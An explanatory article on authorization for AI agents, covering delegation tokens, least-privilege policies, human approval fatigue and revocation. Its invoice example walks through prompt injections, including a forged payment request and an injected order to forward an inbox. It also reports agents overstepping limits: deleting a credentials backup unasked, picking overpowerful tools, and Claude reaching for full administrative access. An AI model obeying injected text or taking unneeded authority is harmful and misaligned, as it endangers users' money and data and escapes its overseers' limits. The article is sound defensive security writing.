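A server that takes part in each delegation can apply the company's current policy, refuse bad requests and record every grant. But each delegation then has to wait for the server, and none can happen while it is down. The delay matters more when agents start many short-lived sub-agents in quick succession, some of them at other companies. Holders who narrow tokens offline avoid the delay, but the issuer may not know which narrower tokens exist, which makes them harder to cancel.

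### A token format for agents

Niyikiza's draft standard, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026), combines offline narrowing with OAuth's existing token formats. Tenuo makes the reference implementation. The draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes OAuth standards. Niyikiza published the first version in March 2026, and it expired in September. The second version, published in June, expires on 17 December 2026.

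The March version had two types of token. A delegation token, suited to a planning agent, let its holder create further tokens but not call tools. An execution token let its holder call tools. Whenever the type changed from one token to the next, the new token had to name a different key, so that the same key could not be used both to plan and to act. But a planning agent could still do both by generating a second key and issuing itself an execution token.

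The June version drops the two token types. Any token can be used to create another, up to a maximum chain length, and an agent can call a tool only with the last token in the chain. Niyikiza still recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that act, but no longer requires them.

Each token lists the tools its holder may call and restricts their arguments, the values supplied with a call, such as a supplier and an amount. It also contains an expiry time and the holder's public key. Before allowing a call, the enforcement point checks that:

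1. The holder of each token signed the next one.
2. The chain is no longer than its tokens allow.
3. No token outlasts the one it came from.
4. No token permits a call that the one before it would refuse.
5. Each token contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact token it came from.
6. The holder of the last token signed this particular call.

The fifth check prevents an agent from moving a token between tasks. If an orchestrator holds similar grants for October's and November's invoices, an agent can't present a token derived from the October grant as one derived from the November grant.

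#### The subset rule

The fourth check is the central one. Let C(T) be the set of calls, including their arguments, that token T permits. Then

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

A call's arguments can take infinitely many values, so the enforcement point compares restrictions instead of calls. A new range must lie within the old range, a new list of allowed values must be a subset of the old list, and a new list of banned values must include every value in the old one. If the draft has no rule for comparing two kinds of restriction, the enforcement point refuses.

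The March version also allowed regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. Comparing two of them is hard in general, and that version accepted a new one only if its text was identical to the old one's. The June version removes them from the core format and keeps nine simpler kinds of restriction.

Niyikiza describes the fourth check as the novel part of the design. An automated search covering up to eight restrictions and eight values has found no errors in its rules, but formal verification is still in progress. Even if the check is correct, it only prevents authority from widening. An orchestrator can still give every sub-agent its full authority, because the subset rule allows a sub-agent's authority to equal the orchestrator's.

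#### Unlisted arguments

If a token restricts any argument of a tool, the enforcement point rejects calls that include unlisted arguments or omit listed ones. Suppose the pay tool takes a supplier and an amount, and an update adds an optional argument for a different bank account. An agent with an older token that lists only the supplier and amount can't use the new argument, even though nobody explicitly forbade it.

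A token derived from this one must list exactly the same arguments, because adding the bank account would permit calls that the first token does not allow, and dropping the supplier would permit calls without a required argument. To allow any value for an argument, the issuer has to list it and mark it as unrestricted.

The exception is a tool with no listed arguments, which the token permits with any arguments. An issuer who leaves the list empty by mistake therefore grants much more authority than one who fills in half of it.

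#### Binding a token to a key

The signature in the sixth check covers the tool's name, the arguments and the time, so a stolen token is useless without its holder's private key. Agents' tokens need this protection because they often pass through messages and model inputs that other components can read. The program surrounding the model should hold the private key, since Bucci and colleagues doubt that language models can protect secrets from a clever prompt. A hijacked model can still send that program a harmful call to sign, so binding a token to a key does not stop its proper holder from misusing it.

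For a harmless lookup, the draft allows the enforcement point to accept any signed call that is recent, typically to within 30 seconds. For payments and other actions with side effects, it must also keep a record of the signed calls it has accepted, so that nobody can replay one. A payment service can verify the chain of tokens offline, but it needs this record to use the format safely.

Neil (2026), a reviewer on the mailing list, asked what would prevent a sub-agent from sending a parent token back to the orchestrator. If the sub-agent presented the orchestrator's token directly to the payment service, the sixth check would fail because the sub-agent doesn't have the orchestrator's key. But if the orchestrator accepted the returned token as proof of the sub-agent's authority, it could sign the requested call itself. That would make the orchestrator a confused deputy, so agents also need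 to check the authority behind each other's requests.

### Intersecting the user's permissions with the agent's

Some companies give agents standing permissions, as they do employees. When such an agent works for a user, a common rule limits it to actions permitted to both agent and user, like the defence that Felt and colleagues designed for Android apps. When the invoice company's orchestrator works for the finance clerk, it can pay the 20 suppliers but can't read the payroll folder. When several agents form a chain, the system intersects all their permissions. If each token in the chain is a subset of the one before it, the final token is already that intersection.

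The rule can allow too much because it takes no account of the task. If only the printer's bill is due, the clerk and the orchestrator still share the right to pay 19 other suppliers. The system can fix this by intersecting both sets of permissions, P, with a grant G for the specific task:

P(effective) = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ G.

A strict intersection of the caller's and the service's permissions can also allow too little. Hardy's compiler needed to write to the statistics file, which its customers had no right to do, so a strict intersection would have stopped it from keeping statistics. A service like this needs some authority of its own, and its programmers have to keep that authority separate from what it does at the caller's request.

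*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also proposes tying permissions to the task. An agent that delegates part of its work would pass on only the resources that part requires, and only for specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. It would do this with Delegation Capability Tokens, which add restrictions to a credential as macaroons and Biscuit do.

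Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, agents would get permission only when needed and only for the duration of the task, sometimes with a person's approval. They also suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. For example, an agent may be competent to make payments but unable to judge which other agents to trust with them. It might then have to ask an outside verifier before passing that authority on.

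### The invoice task through two hops

Suppose the company uses Niyikiza's format and the printer's bill is €1,200. The company's server issues a token to the orchestrator. The orchestrator derives one for the paying sub-agent, which derives another for a transfer sub-agent that will make this single payment.

| Token holder | Tools | Suppliers | Amount per payment | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
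| Orchestrator | read invoices, pay | all 20 | up to €5,000 | 18:00 |
| Paying sub-agent | pay | printer, caterer, courier | up to €2,000 | 15:00 |
| Transfer sub-agent | pay | printer | exactly €1,200 | 14:10 |

At 14:05 the transfer sub-agent signs a call to pay the printer €1,200 and sends it with all three tokens. The payment service starts with the company's public key, verifies each link and compares the call with the last token. It makes the payment because everything matches.

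Now suppose the transfer sub-agent reads the caterer's false claim that the printer has transferred the debt. If it tries to pay the caterer, the payment service rejects the request because the sub-agent's token covers only the printer. The paying sub-agent could have made that payment, but the second hop left the transfer sub-agent no choice about whom to pay.

Narrowing authority would not have helped if the paying sub-agent had read the claim first, because it could have derived a token for paying the caterer €1,200 and every check would have passed. Niyikiza acknowledges in the draft that a compromised or misdirected agent can narrow authority in a way that serves an attacker.

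An agent can also narrow its own authority. Bucci and colleagues recommend that the holder of a grant covering several resources derive a grant for just one of them before acting on it, and use that narrower grant for the request. The paying sub-agent could do this for each bill when its program starts on that bill, so that if it mixed up two suppliers, the request would be refused instead of causing a wrong payment.

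### A total that several agents share

The token for the transfer sub-agent fixes the payee and the amount, but not the number of payments. The agent could sign a new call before 14:10 and pay the printer another €1,200. The payment service's record of past calls would not stop this, because the new call is not a replay. Niyikiza's draft leaves the number and order of permitted calls to other controls, such as rate limits and monitoring.

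The gap gets larger as an orchestrator adds sub-agents. The company set a total of €30,000 for the month's invoices. Suppose its tokens include this ceiling, the payment service keeps a running total for each token holder, and the orchestrator passes the ceiling on to eight sub-agents. Every token passes the subset rule, because €30,000 is no more than the orchestrator's own ceiling. Each sub-agent then makes six payments of €5,000, and together they spend

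8 × €30,000 = €240,000.

No agent has exceeded its limit. The subset rule compares each token with its parent, and the company's limit applies to the sum across all of them. If B is the budget and Sᵢ is what sub-agent i spends, the tokens ensure that each Sᵢ ≤ B, but the company needs

S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈ ≤ B.

The orchestrator could divide the budget and give each sub-agent €3,750. This is safe if the payment service enforces each share, but a sub-agent would have to refuse a valid bill for €4,500 even if the others had spent nothing. This approach also relies on the orchestrator to divide the budget correctly. The payment service checks one chain at a time, from the company's server to the agent making the call, so it doesn't take the other seven tokens into account. A hijacked orchestrator could give each sub-agent the full €30,000, and each chain would still pass the check. To prevent this,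 a server could deduct each share from the orchestrator's budget before issuing it, but this brings back the server that offline narrowing was meant to avoid.

Alternatively, the payment service could keep a single counter for the whole task. All eight chains start with the same token, so the service can find the counter by that token's identifier. For each request, it would add the new amount to the total so far, refuse if the sum exceeds €30,000, and otherwise record the new total and pay.

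The service must check and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each request €3,000 when the total is €27,000. Both requests would pass, and the total would reach €33,000. If the agents can pay through two separate banks, both banks have to consult the same counter, or the company has to divide the budget between them.

Wrappers can also enforce a shared budget. The programmer gives eight wrappers a reference to the same counter, and each checks it before paying. With macaroons, a caveat could require fresh approval from a separate budget service for each payment. All of these designs need a component that records what the agents have already spent, because a token carried by one agent can't track what the others are doing.

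### Should an issuer be able to forbid delegation?

The three-token chain above is possible only if the company lets the paying sub-agent delegate. SPKI's grants included a flag that could forbid this, and Niyikiza's tokens contain a maximum delegation depth, which later holders can lower but not raise. Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such restrictions make systems less secure.

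In Karp's main example, someone has permission to query and update a database but has reached the maximum delegation depth. They want to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. The safe way is to give the program a credential that allows only queries, but the depth limit prevents them from creating one. They might then hand over their full credential, and the program could change the database in their name. The records wouldn't show whether the person or the program had made the change.

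An agent that can't share a credential can still relay requests. The transfer sub-agent could ask the paying sub-agent to make each payment, and the payment service would see only the paying sub-agent. A limit on delegation doesn't prevent this relaying, which hides who is behind each request. Bucci and colleagues, whose report Karp edited, add that language-model agents have been known to circumvent rules to complete their tasks.

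Depth limits also require the issuer to know how other organisations work. A maximum depth of three may suit everyone today but fail when a supplier adds a step for a second signature. Karp would replace the ban with a request not to delegate, or to delegate only under a stated policy. Anyone who departs from the request could give a reason, and the issuer could learn from the recorded exceptions.

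In the March version of the draft, Niyikiza argued instead for a maximum delegation depth, because each additional holder is another agent whose key, software and behaviour the issuer has to trust, often without knowing that it exists. The maximum limits how far authority can spread before someone has to return to the issuer for a new grant. In the June version, Niyikiza keeps the limit, partly because very long chains could also overload the enforcement point, but warns that a low limit may lead agents to reuse broader tokens. Niyikiza also thanks Karp for discussing delegation depth.

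Karp's remedy relies on people being willing to follow a reasonable policy. A hijacked agent has no such willingness, so asking it not to delegate won't stop it. With a hard limit, the agent can still relay requests, but the payment service will reject a chain that is too long. This is useful if the issuer wants every further grant to go through its own server.

Depth is also a poor measure of how many agents the issuer has to trust. The paying sub-agent uses up a level when it narrows its own token before a payment, even though no new agent is involved, but uses none when it relays requests for ten other agents. If the company set the maximum depth to 1, the transfer sub-agent could not have its own token for a single €1,200 payment, so the paying sub-agent would have to make the payment with a token that covers three suppliers and up to €2,000.

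A company that wants to keep other agents from using a sub-agent's authority has to control which agents can communicate. In an object-capability system, the paying sub-agent can't delegate to another agent or relay that agent's requests if it has no connection to that agent. Controlling connections takes more work than putting a depth limit in a token, but it also prevents relaying, which a depth limit does not.

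## How is the smallest sufficient authority for a task chosen?

A payment service can check that a sub-agent's token is narrower than the orchestrator's, but someone first has to decide how narrow it should be. For the invoice task, the company has to do so before anyone has read the invoices.

Suppose this month's folder contains the printer's usual bill, a first bill from a plumber who fixed a leak last week, and the forged request for payment to a new account. The company could either let its agents pay only the 20 verified suppliers or let them pay any account named on an invoice.

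| | Pay the 20 suppliers | Pay any account on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Printer's bill | paid | paid |
| Plumber's genuine bill | refused | paid |
| Forged request | refused | paid |

The first grant is too narrow to finish the job, and the second is broad enough to allow a payment to a forger. No rule based on known accounts can distinguish the plumber from the forger, because the company has never paid either of them.

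### Why the request does not settle the grant

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Until the agent opens the email, the only known requirement is that it search the mailbox. The email asks it to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, which requires three more tools. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another tool. Both the genuine request and the attack reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

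Users also leave limits unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, only two of which it counted as rubbish. Three of the agents also deleted a backup of login credentials, though no attacker was involved.

Agents that choose their own authority often take more than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked the company's model Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

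Even when every step is known, a task may have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares grants by the operations they permit. If a task needs the set of operations T, and grant F permits the set A(F), then F is sufficient when

T ⊆ A(F).

One sufficient grant is smaller than another if it permits only some of the operations the other permits. Sometimes neither is smaller, because each permits something the other does not. For example, an agent can read a project's metadata in Google's BigQuery database service with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services but can change data, so it risks more damage. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services, so it exposes more data.

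Xu found such ties in about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. A program generated the tasks from the companies' published permission tables, so the rates may differ for real work. When Xu asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient grants, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list matched or beat their choice on all four of Xu's risk measures, such as the number of services reached.

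### Treating the user's choice as the grant

People already tell programs which file to use by picking it in a dialog box. On an ordinary desktop, the program could have opened any of the user's files anyway. With a powerbox, the user's choice is what gives the program access:

1. The program starts with no access to the user's files and asks the powerbox for one.
2. The powerbox, a trusted component that has the user's authority, shows the dialog.
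3. The user picks a file.
4. The powerbox gives the program a capability for that file alone.

CapDesk, an experimental desktop from the early 2000s, worked this way. Polaris, from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, brought the idea to existing Windows programs. It ran each program in a restricted account, copied in the files the user opened, and copied the changes back. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) mentions user-driven access control, a similar proposal for phones in which actions the user already takes also grant permission.

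When a user chooses an item in a powerbox, the choice also grants access to it, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate security question. Hardy's capability solution for the compiler combined designation and authority in the same way. In the invoice task, the clerk could confirm that the plumber did the work and then choose the plumber from the company's records. The payment service would then add only the plumber to the payees the agent can pay. The forged request wouldn't add a payee, because text in an invoice can't operate the powerbox dialog.

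The method suits tasks where the user knows which files or people are involved. The user with the to-do email didn't know this, and a clerk who has to pick every invoice and payee might as well do the job by hand. The choice leaves some limits unset, such as the amount to pay the plumber. The powerbox must also build its list from the company's own records, because an agent that could write the entries could list the forger's account under the plumber's name.

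### Templates revised from logs

For recurring work, a company can write the grant in advance. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal from the network company Cloudflare, has a person define a template once for each kind of task. When a run starts, the system intersects the template with the authority of the user and the agent, as in the formula for task grants above. The company maintains one template per kind of task, however many agents it starts.

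Someone still has to get the template right, and Silverlock notes that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support requests. The proposed Grant Review Loop uses logs to suggest removing permissions that many successful runs never use. It suggests adding a permission when the same refusal keeps accompanying failed work and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, and any change applies only to future runs.

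Neither pattern is conclusive, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that reconciles a finance team's ledgers every night. Its template lets it contact a supplier's support desk when something goes wrong, and an attacker's text tells it to send the account history there. Deleting that permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer contact the support desk about genuine problems. Silverlock instead has the system withdraw the permission during the run, before the agent sees protected data.

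Another way to review a permission is to run the task without it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rule files that coding agents read, which an attacker can alter to request excessive permissions. The tool removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the results still pass the tests, that task did not need the permission. This is stronger evidence than a log that shows no use, but it can also miss a permission needed only in rare cases.

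Silverlock reports no measurements, but *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that fixed grants can be too wide in practice. It examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete messages. These permissions covered 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough.

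A template listing the 20 suppliers would handle the printer's bill every month. The plumber would have to wait for a new template, and the log would show two refused payments to unknown accounts but not which one was genuine.

### Policies written from the request

A language model can write a new policy for each request, including requests nobody planned for. In Conseca, a design from *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), the model writes the policy before the agent starts. It receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, this context included email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files.

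For each command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, with what arguments, and why. For example, when a user named Alice asked the agent to reply to urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send mail only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. It banned deleting mail. Ordinary code then checked each command against the policy, so nothing the agent read could change the outcome of a check.

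Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0 | yes |

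Conseca permitted the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small, with one planted message, but it shows that a policy for each request can block an action without banning it from every task. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca does not solve the problem of the to-do email. A model can't predict what the email will require without seeing it.

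Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, lets the policy change as the agent learns more:

1. A model writes the first policy from the request and the list of tools.
2. Ordinary code blocks any call that the policy doesn't allow.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing what the call returned.
4. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
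5. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two.

The system adopts the new policy automatically only if it is a subset of the old one, just as a child token must be a subset of its parent in Niyikiza's scheme. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the to-do example, the three tools for the summary need approval, and so would the tool for forwarding the inbox.

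Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in banking, travel and office tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

In the setting that produced the 1.0% figure, the solver's check could not have stopped any attack, because the system accepted every expansion. The rate was low because the model rarely proposed the rules an attacker wanted. On ASB, a second benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine ones.

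Progent also worked on a system with a coordinator and six sub-agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its single policy covered the whole system, so it limited what the group could do but did not give each sub-agent a smaller share of that authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design for coding agents that sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool output. The delegating agent then proposes a grant for each sub-agent. An attacker's text may have influenced the delegating agent by then, but it came too late to affect the ceiling.

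### When the policy writer is misled

Conseca and Progent treat the user's request as trusted, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste in text from web pages and other untrusted sources. If the clerk pastes a supplier's email into the request, any instruction hidden in it reaches the policy writer before there is a policy. File names carry a similar risk in Conseca's prototype, because a supplier may have chosen the name of an invoice file. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantees depend on assuming the policy writer is safe. It adds that a hijacked agent could cause harm through a series of actions that each look harmless and comply with the policy.

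Progent's solver detects when a misled model tries to add authority to a policy, but not when it removes the wrong authority. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and false information in a tool's output convinces the model that the attacker's Slack name is the user's. The model then rewrites the policy to allow messages only to the attacker. Because the new policy allows only a subset of what the old one did, the system adopts it without asking anyone. Niyikiza's tokens have the same weakness.

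Policy writers also make mistakes when there is no attacker. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that it did not. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce the unneeded permissions but would not fix the missing ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

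### Calculating permissions from a plan

MiniScope, the system by Zhu and colleagues, replaces the policy-writing model with a calculation. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. The system looks up which OAuth scopes, the named permissions that a service offers, would allow each call. It then finds the cheapest set that covers the plan. Let x_v be 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it does not. The system minimises

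Σ_v cost(v) · x_v

while ensuring that at least one chosen scope allows each call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. This choice of cost settles the ties that Xu describes, but a company that worries more about changes to its data than about leaks might prefer a different one.

The researchers also gave the same plans to language models and asked for the smallest permissions. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the calculation in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models did so in 20% to 34%. The calculation and the later permission checks added only 1% to 6% to running time.

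The calculation gives the right permissions for the plan, but an attacker may have hijacked the agent that wrote the plan. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a message contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds a deletion to its plan, MiniScope correctly calculates that this requires full access to Gmail, and the user sees a request for that access. The defence works only if the user notices that a reply shouldn't require deleting anything. If the user had already granted full access, no new request would appear. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. The study covered single agents and left multi-agent systems for later work.

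### Asking a person at run time

Early evidence on how people respond to permission requests came from phones. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. For a 2012 study, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

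Android asked for permission once per app, but a coding agent may ask dozens of times a day. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test for carelessness, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline often called approval fatigue.

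An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default for many users in August 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, their refusal rate of one in seven is low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

Developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more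 freely, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" approves running whatever code is in that file.

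In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who set rules in advance blocked fewer of an agent's excessive actions than people who decided on each action separately. The experiment had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided on each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the result.

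Approvals are poor evidence for widening a template. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them and 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a whole task than at a single command.

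The invoice company could use a template to cover its 20 suppliers, so that its clerk only has to decide on the plumber's bill and the forged request. An "allow" button next to the agent's summary of the invoice would make it easy for the clerk to approve both. If the clerk instead has to choose a new payee from the company's record of completed work, they will find the plumber but not the forger.

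## How is authority taken back from an agent and those it delegated to?

Suppose the clerk notices at 14:05 that the paying sub-agent is preparing payments nobody asked for. The company wants to immediately revoke the paying sub-agent's authority, and any authority it has passed on, while the reading sub-agent keeps working. How fast it can do this depends on how it granted the authority. The company can switch off a wrapper it runs, but other services may accept a token without checking with the company.

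### The claim that capabilities cannot be revoked

Once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource. Many researchers wrongly concluded from this that capability systems could not take access back at all. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper that calls revocation "infeasible" in systems built on unforgeable references.

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, considers two obvious ways to revoke a program's capability. Sending the program a weaker capability doesn't help, because the program can keep the old one and use both. Searching the program's memory for copies is difficult because they are "moving targets" while the program runs, and some may already have reached other programs.

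The solution is to hand out access to an intermediary instead of the resource. Miller and colleagues describe it with a forwarder F and a revoker R:

1. The orchestrator creates F and R, gives F to the sub-agent and keeps R.
2. The sub-agent sends its requests to F, which passes them through R to the payment service.
3. To end the access, the orchestrator tells R to stop. R drops its reference to the payment service, and F no longer leads anywhere.

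If the sub-agent has given F to a helper, the helper loses access at the same moment as the sub-agent, because F was the only access either of them had. This design adds an off switch to the wrapper used for narrowing authority.

Redell called such an intermediary a "standard escape hatch" and objected that every access needs an extra call. The thesis proposed building the indirection into the operating system. Each program that passed a capability on could add its own link to the chain and break it later, without knowing where the copies had gone. The giver still has to decide in advance which capabilities to make revocable. Redell advised doing so whenever there is any doubt about the recipient, which covers every agent that reads documents from strangers.

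Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that the impossibility claim survived for so long after Redell because its supporters counted permissions. The sub-agent still has permission to use F after the orchestrator has switched R off, so by that count nothing has been revoked, even though the sub-agent has lost its authority over the company's money. Counting permissions can also mislead an investigator. Two researchers proposed in 1984 that a security officer should get a list of everyone with access to a compromised object, but Miller and Shapiro point out that the list would omit anyone who reached the object through a forwarder.

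### Membranes

Revoking a single forwarder can leave some access in place. Suppose the sub-agent uses F to ask the payment service for the printer's account record, and the service replies with a direct reference to that record. The new reference bypasses F, so R can't revoke it.

A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction. *JS membranes*, an article on building them in JavaScript, explains that an object obtained through a wrapped object is also wrapped. All the wrappers share one kill switch, and when someone triggers it, the wrappers stop forwarding and drop their targets. Code that also holds a direct reference from elsewhere can still use that reference. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* gives machine-checked proofs for both the forwarder and the membrane.

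Plain values such as numbers and strings normally cross a membrane unwrapped. This is a serious limit for language-model agents, because they mostly exchange text. Triggering the switch won't take back a bank statement that an agent has already read, and a bearer token that crossed as a string will still work.

### How a verifier learns that a token is cancelled

Disabling an account doesn't by itself cancel the tokens already issued to it. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service receiving a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, usually checks the signature and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself, without querying Entra ID again. The service therefore can't tell if an administrator disabled the account a minute after Entra ID issued the token.

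The simplest way to take back authority is to wait for the token to expire. Faster methods all require messages. The verifier can regularly download a list of cancelled tokens or check each token with the issuer as it arrives, or the issuer can send a notice when it cancels one. Expiry times are useful even with a list because, as Bucci and colleagues note, a verifier can delete its record of a cancelled grant once the grant would have expired anyway.

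*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) compares how the main specifications for delegated authority handle revocation. Even those that let agents delegate offline need a network connection to report a revocation or learn of it, and none can revoke a grant while the network is split. Under one specification, KYA-OS, the verifier must treat an unreachable revocation list as a revocation. This is the safe choice for the company's money, but an outage at the list's server also stops every honest agent.

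### How many calls the agent has left

The number of calls a hijacked agent can still make after the company revokes its token is

n = r × min(T, D),

where r is the number of calls it makes per second, T is the time until its token expires and D is the time until the enforcement point learns of the revocation. At two calls a second, a fresh five-minute token that the service checks offline leaves 2 × 300 = 600 calls. If a revocation signal arrives in four seconds, the agent has 2 × 4 = 8. When the company acts at a random moment in the token's life, the average for the five-minute token is 300.

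Checking online puts more load on the issuer. A verifier that asks the issuer about every call sends 600 queries in five minutes, while an offline verifier needs one new token in that time. With 100 agents, the issuer would handle 200 queries a second instead of one renewal every three seconds. The company could issue four-second tokens, which would limit a revoked agent to eight calls without any revocation signal. But it would have to renew each token every eight calls, and if its server failed, all its agents would stop within four seconds.

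Even eight calls can be too many, because six payments of €5,000 use up the whole €30,000 budget, and the agent can make them in under three seconds. So for payments, the spending limit protects the company better than a fast signal does. Speed matters more for an agent copying files, because each call takes another document and no budget limits the total.

### Pushed signals

Microsoft uses the signal approach for Outlook, Teams and its other office services. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the company first tried shorter token lifetimes, but they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. The services now subscribe to certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account or revoking its sessions. When notified of one, a service refuses the user's token even if the token hasn't expired.

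Microsoft aims for signals to take effect in near real time but warns that they can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day, unless an administrator also revokes the user's session. The system doesn't cover guest accounts, which companies commonly use for outsiders. Because Microsoft relies on signals to end access, it lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal lifetime as 60 to 90 minutes and cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

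The table applies the formula to these delays, for an agent making two calls a second.

| What ends the access | Longest delay | Calls left |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that arrives promptly | 4 seconds | 8 |
| Expiry of a five-minute token | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Microsoft's signal at its slowest | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Expiry of a one-hour token | 1 hour | 7,200 |
| Expiry of a 28-hour token when the signal is lost | 28 hours | 201,600 |

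A long-lived token with a slow signal can thus be worse than a short-lived token with no signal. Long-lived tokens with signals suit people, who click a few times a minute and dislike signing in again. An agent can renew a token without that inconvenience and can do far more in 15 minutes, so a company has good reason to combine signals with short lifetimes.

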